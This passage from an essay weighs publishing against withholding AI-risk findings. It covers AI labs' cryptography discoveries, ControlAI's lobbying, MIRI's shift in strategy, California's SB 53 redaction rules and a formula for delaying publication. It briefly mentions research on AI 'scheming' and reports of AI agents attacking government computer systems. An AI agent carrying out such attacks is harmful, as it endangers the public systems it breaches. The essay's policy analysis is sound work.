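Publication and silence are the two extremes, and most of the useful choices lie between them.

| Form of release | What it offers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Anyone can check the evidence and work on a defence | Nobody can take it back |
| Omission of details | The public can still debate the policy | Critics can't check everything, and skilled readers may fill the gaps |
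| Private briefing | Chosen defenders can act on the full evidence | They may ignore it, leak it or use it for their own ends |
| Delay | Defenders get time to prepare | Attackers may get there first |
| Silence | Attackers learn nothing from the author | Neither do defenders |

The researcher could combine these options by briefing the company now, publishing the policy argument without the test after the company has fixed its safeguard, and giving the regulator a confidential annex. If the company won't fix the safeguard, she can go to the regulator sooner.

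OpenAI combined delay and omission in 2019, when it described its text generator GPT-2 but held back the largest versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version, partly to show that holding back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe are less sure that it is futile, since fewer people can rebuild a model than can download one. Even so, a delay helps only if someone uses the time to prepare.

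The largest current case involves encryption. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They did publicly recommend that everyone move to newer "post-quantum" standards that don't share the weaknesses. Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

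Although cryptography runs as software, this weakness lies in the mathematics, so a programmer can't patch it in a fortnight. Organisations everywhere have to replace the systems that rely on that mathematics, which makes the problem closer to that of the master keys. That is a strong reason to withhold the method. But saying nothing would also have done harm, because adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and each month of delay lets them collect more.

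The companies' approach used private briefings as well. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who confirmed that his side had been briefed and couldn't share all the details. Prince still told people which two common types of encryption to replace, which was useful to defenders but also showed attackers where to look for weaknesses.

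Partial disclosure left much uncertainty, because readers who can't see the evidence have to guess how frightened to be. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption, but that businesses should still switch quickly. The companies also didn't control the timing. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that they had been talking privately with the government since the summer, and that the National Security Agency then issued its public warning sooner than they expected.

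The government also asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, according to VandeHei, who could not establish whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the results. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports careful disclosure of findings that threaten systems in use, but objects to slowing the research. She argues that discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few laboratories, and that cryptography has become strong because people keep trying to break it. Goldwasser won the Turing Award for her work in the field, but she also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and the laboratories that quoted her have their own reasons to continue the research.

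Her distinction is still a good one. On November 30 Anthropic had openly published different results, on the lattice mathematics behind some post-quantum encryption. The attack described in those results would need quantum computers far beyond anything available, so other researchers could study it long before anyone could use it. Anthropic withheld one finding and published another within a week, and both choices make sense given what an attacker could do with each.

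Goldwasser's case for continuing the research is strongest when the research leads to better defences. It is weaker for work like Urbina's, where a longer list of poisons would not have protected anyone. The think tank researcher's work falls somewhere in between. Testing more safeguards could help companies repair them, but only if she can tell the companies what she finds.

### Deciding when to review the choice

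Any decision to hold something back should come with a date, because a delay without one easily becomes permanent. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss the risks. They met at Asilomar in California the following February and agreed on guidelines for resuming. Researchers kept to the pause, perhaps because they could see how it would end.

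The researcher could write down why she left the test out and review the decision in six months. She should review it sooner if the company repairs the safeguard, if someone else publishes the result, or if attackers start using it. In the last two cases secrecy protects much less, and defenders may urgently need what she knows. She should also reconsider if legislators reject the rule because they don't believe the danger is real. That wouldn't automatically justify publishing the test, but it would mean the shorter version of her argument had failed, and she could offer to demonstrate the problem to them in private.

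## Counting the cost of silence: objections to secrecy and the replies

The harm done by withholding a finding is hard to see. If an attacker uses a published paper, investigators may be able to trace the damage to it, but if the paper is withheld, nobody can point to the mistake an outside reader would have caught or the law a better-informed minister would have passed. Critics of secrecy think these losses are large.

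### Mistakes that outsiders would catch

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI safety research moved out of universities and into companies and nonprofits, where a small, homogeneous community now does much of it with too little outside scrutiny. Some language researchers complain that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models keep reinventing existing methods. Another group compares research on "scheming" by AI systems to the ape language studies of 50 years ago, when confirmation bias misled well-meaning scientists. Most of the scheming papers come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected very powerful AI soon.

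Publication alone doesn't guarantee useful criticism, as this work shows, but an unpublished argument gets even less. A policy researcher who privately tells officials that China is about to start racing may have misread a Chinese planning document, and the person who could correct her may be someone she has never met.

One reply comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that helped to found the field. Its *2018 Update* (2018) compares MIRI's unfinished ideas to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into equations. Outsiders who read MIRI's papers often misunderstood them anyway. This is a fair defence of keeping rough notes private, but it doesn't cover a finished argument that somebody is already using to advise a government.

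### Officials who have never heard the warning

Gabriel Alfour devised the lobbying strategy of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, Alfour (2026) wrote that most politicians have never heard that AI might cause human extinction, because the organisations that believe it avoid telling them. He calls the habit of finding respectable alternatives to saying it the "Spectre". Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians couldn't accept such a message. But in Alfour's experience, persuading lawmakers is the easiest step because they want to stay alive, and the hard part is getting their attention and informing them.

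When the essay came out in February, ControlAI had briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and 112 supported its campaign. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, reports 125 supporters by May 5. Both writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, and they declared the conflict of interest. Ninety-three of the supporters sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the rest sat in the devolved legislatures. About three staff members did the briefing, starting with no contacts. Roughly half of the politicians who met them and did not already support the campaign went on to sign. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* reports that the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries and has over 30 supporters in Canada.

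These figures show that politicians will listen to a warning about extinction and that many will sign one. The experts who told ControlAI otherwise were wrong. It is less clear how much a signature matters. The signatories note that prominent scientists and company leaders take the risk of extinction seriously, say superintelligent AI would compromise security, and ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, but they don't ask for a ban.

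A critic commenting on Alfour's essay counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories at the time. In the same month, 33 had signed a motion about AI chatbots. The critic also checked five of ControlAI's signatories and found that only one, Ben Lake, had spoken about superintelligence. By comparison, Friends of the Earth collected 412 MPs' signatures in its campaign for what became the Climate Change Act of 2008. No one has briefed a similar group of lawmakers with a milder message, so we can't conclude from the figures that bluntness works better.

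Later events favour Alfour. On September 8, 2026, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Lake was due to lead the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber in November (Davies, 2026, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*).

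But the government declined to support Sobel's bill, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill." Pressure also came from sources other than ControlAI. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, points to an Anthropic researcher's public resignation and to reports of AI agents attacking government computer systems in Australia, the United States and Canada.

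A defender of caution can accept nearly all of this, since ControlAI could warn lawmakers without describing how to build or misuse anything. Alfour mainly objects to people softening their message to look respectable, which is different from withholding a method.

Brundage's old warning about arms races does apply to one part of ControlAI's message. The group defines superintelligence as AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation", and a government could take that as a reason to build it first. The British lawmakers who responded asked for regulation instead, but Britain is an easy test, since Narayan himself says it lacks the energy and data centres to build such a system. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the group has also briefed more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, where the same definition could have a different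 effect.

Public alarm can do harm in other ways. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a violent attack may have been a foreseeable result of how the AI safety community raised the alarm. The man it describes had reportedly posted 34 messages in an online forum run by the activist group PauseAI, which condemned the attack. One case can't show how often warnings lead to violence, but it is a reason to pair a frightening claim with something lawful readers can do about it.

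### Influence that stays in a small circle

A researcher who shares a finding only with people she trusts will probably share it with people she knows. In AI safety, these people often have the same funders, and some of them live together or date one another. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which reported the figure. Sources told Transformer that people generally handle the resulting conflicts of interest in good faith, but an outsider can't tell whether a private recommendation is based on good evidence or on friendship.

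Trust suffers further when people say one thing in private and another in public. MIRI complained in 2024 that many people at other organisations agreed with it privately but gave the public a weaker version of their views. Alfour considers this dishonest, and thinks anyone who works on AI policy and believes AI could cause extinction should say so very clearly.

The usual defence of keeping information within a small group is that the group works quickly and leaks less. That is a good reason to limit who sees the details of an attack, but those people needn't be friends, since a regulator or a university specialist can keep a secret as well as a colleague can.

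Private lobbying will also continue whether or not researchers take part. lgonza and the co-author counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one for ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. A researcher who refused all private briefings would leave ministers hearing mostly from companies. ControlAI's approach is a reasonable compromise. It briefs politicians in private and then asks them to take a public position, so voters can at least see who has been persuaded and of what.

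### Secrecy that protects a company

A company can use "too dangerous to publish" as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. Transformer reports that from around 2022, as OpenAI and DeepMind turned their research into products, they restricted what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. He said the review process also affected which projects people started, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company might block. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the bar was "much, much lower" for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides.

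This is anonymous testimony about one company, and the two quotations may come from the same person. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and spoke under his own name, said he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he thought that would be harder now. Still, a company has an obvious incentive to keep its unflattering results private, whether or not they would help an attacker.

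A think tank researcher who leaves a failed safeguard test out of her paper gives up some of her best evidence but still publishes her conclusion, whereas a company that suppresses such a test hides the conclusion too. So it helps to ask what someone has withheld, who gains from its absence and whether anyone independent has seen it. Independent researchers should ask themselves the same questions, because they also have reputations and funders to protect.

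### Why MIRI changed course

In 2018 MIRI announced that most of its results would stay internal unless it made an explicit decision to release them. It was looking for basic ideas that would make it possible to safely direct a powerful AI system, and it couldn't predict what else those ideas might lead to. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, and MIRI would want to spread those widely. Others might resemble probability theory, which was central to the discovery of modern machine learning. Since it could take years to tell which kind an idea was, MIRI favoured long delays before publishing.

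MIRI had another reason for secrecy, which critics tend to overlook. Its researchers had noticed themselves flinching from ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. MIRI expected the policy to reduce feedback, weaken recruitment and make it harder to raise money. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Nothing suggests that secrecy caused the failure, but it left outsiders with less to learn from it.

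By 2024 MIRI had made policy and public communication its main priorities. Bourgon (2024) explained in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that MIRI had lost hope of a technical solution arriving in time and gained some hope of an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The public and policymakers had been more receptive than MIRI expected. At a US Senate forum in 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking attendees how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. One MIRI colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that MIRI would do more good through technical research aimed at regulators and laboratories.

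In 2018 MIRI was withholding technical ideas that might help somebody build powerful AI, and in 2024 it was publicising the argument that nobody should build it yet. An organisation can consistently do both, so the change was not simply a move from secrecy to openness. But MIRI had misjudged its audience, which supports Alfour's complaint. His further claim, that the field was ten years late in informing the public, is harder to establish. Bourgon linked the new receptiveness to developments such as the release of ChatGPT, and the same warnings might have found few listeners in 2013.

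### A law that lets companies redact but makes them explain

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, tries to combine accountability with restraint. Its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

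A company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but the public can't obtain those reports through a records request.

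SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with power over the matter, but the act does not list journalists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

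The act took effect on January 1, 2026. The previous month President Trump had signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though such an order can't repeal a state law by itself.

SB 53's weakness is that it lets a company redact to protect trade secrets as well as public safety, and the company makes the first decision about both. The law also doesn't require OpenAI to publish a research paper that its communications staff dislike. Still, its redaction rule is a good one for researchers to adopt voluntarily. A note saying "we have omitted the test procedure because it would help attackers, and the regulator has a copy" takes little effort and lets readers judge how much they are taking on trust.

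### 80,000 Hours takes its case to the public

80,000 Hours has itself moved towards public argument. In 2025 it launched a YouTube channel, AI in Context, whose first video retold AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. 80,000 Hours had once warned researchers about promoting the idea of an AI race, and its video about one has now had millions of views. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because Brundage objected to one-sided promotion, and AI 2027 has one ending in which racing destroys humanity and another in which the leading American company slows down.

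In 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued for preparing policy ideas in advance. In Britain, for example, Sobel and other MPs proposed in March 2026 that ministers should have the power to shut down AI systems or data centres in an emergency. When reports of AI agents attacking government systems appeared that autumn, Parliament already had a draft of such a power. Writing one in the week after an attack would have been much harder, and a draft written in advance doesn't need the details of any particular attack.

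### Whether silence can always be ended later

The best reply to all these objections is that publication is hard to reverse, so for a researcher who is unsure, waiting seems to keep both options open. MIRI made this argument in 2018, but admitted that delay leaves others less time to build on a result and makes it more likely that somebody will waste effort rediscovering it.

A simple calculation shows how far the argument goes. Suppose a publication has probability p of causing harm H, and otherwise brings a benefit B. Waiting would reveal which it is, but there is a chance q that the decision she hopes to influence will be over by then. Publishing now is worth (1 − p)B − pH. Waiting is worth (1 − q)(1 − p)B, because she will publish only if the paper proves harmless and there is still time. Waiting is therefore better when

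pH > q(1 − p)B

If the chance of harm is 10% and the harm would be twice the benefit, she should wait only if the chance of missing the decision is below about 22%. If the harm would be 20 times the benefit, she should wait however close the deadline is. The calculation assumes that she will learn more about the risk while she waits. If nobody will examine the risk, she gains nothing by waiting and may miss the decision.

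Political decisions often have deadlines. MPs proposed the emergency power as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, which they could do only while the bill was before Parliament. Britain holds the one-year presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and campaigners want it to use that year to seek an agreement on superintelligence. A paper on how countries could verify such an agreement would be much less useful in 2028.

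Not everything in a paper has to be published by the same deadline. If legislators vote in March on whether companies must check their users, the think tank researcher has to get her argument to them before then, but she can publish her safeguard test later.
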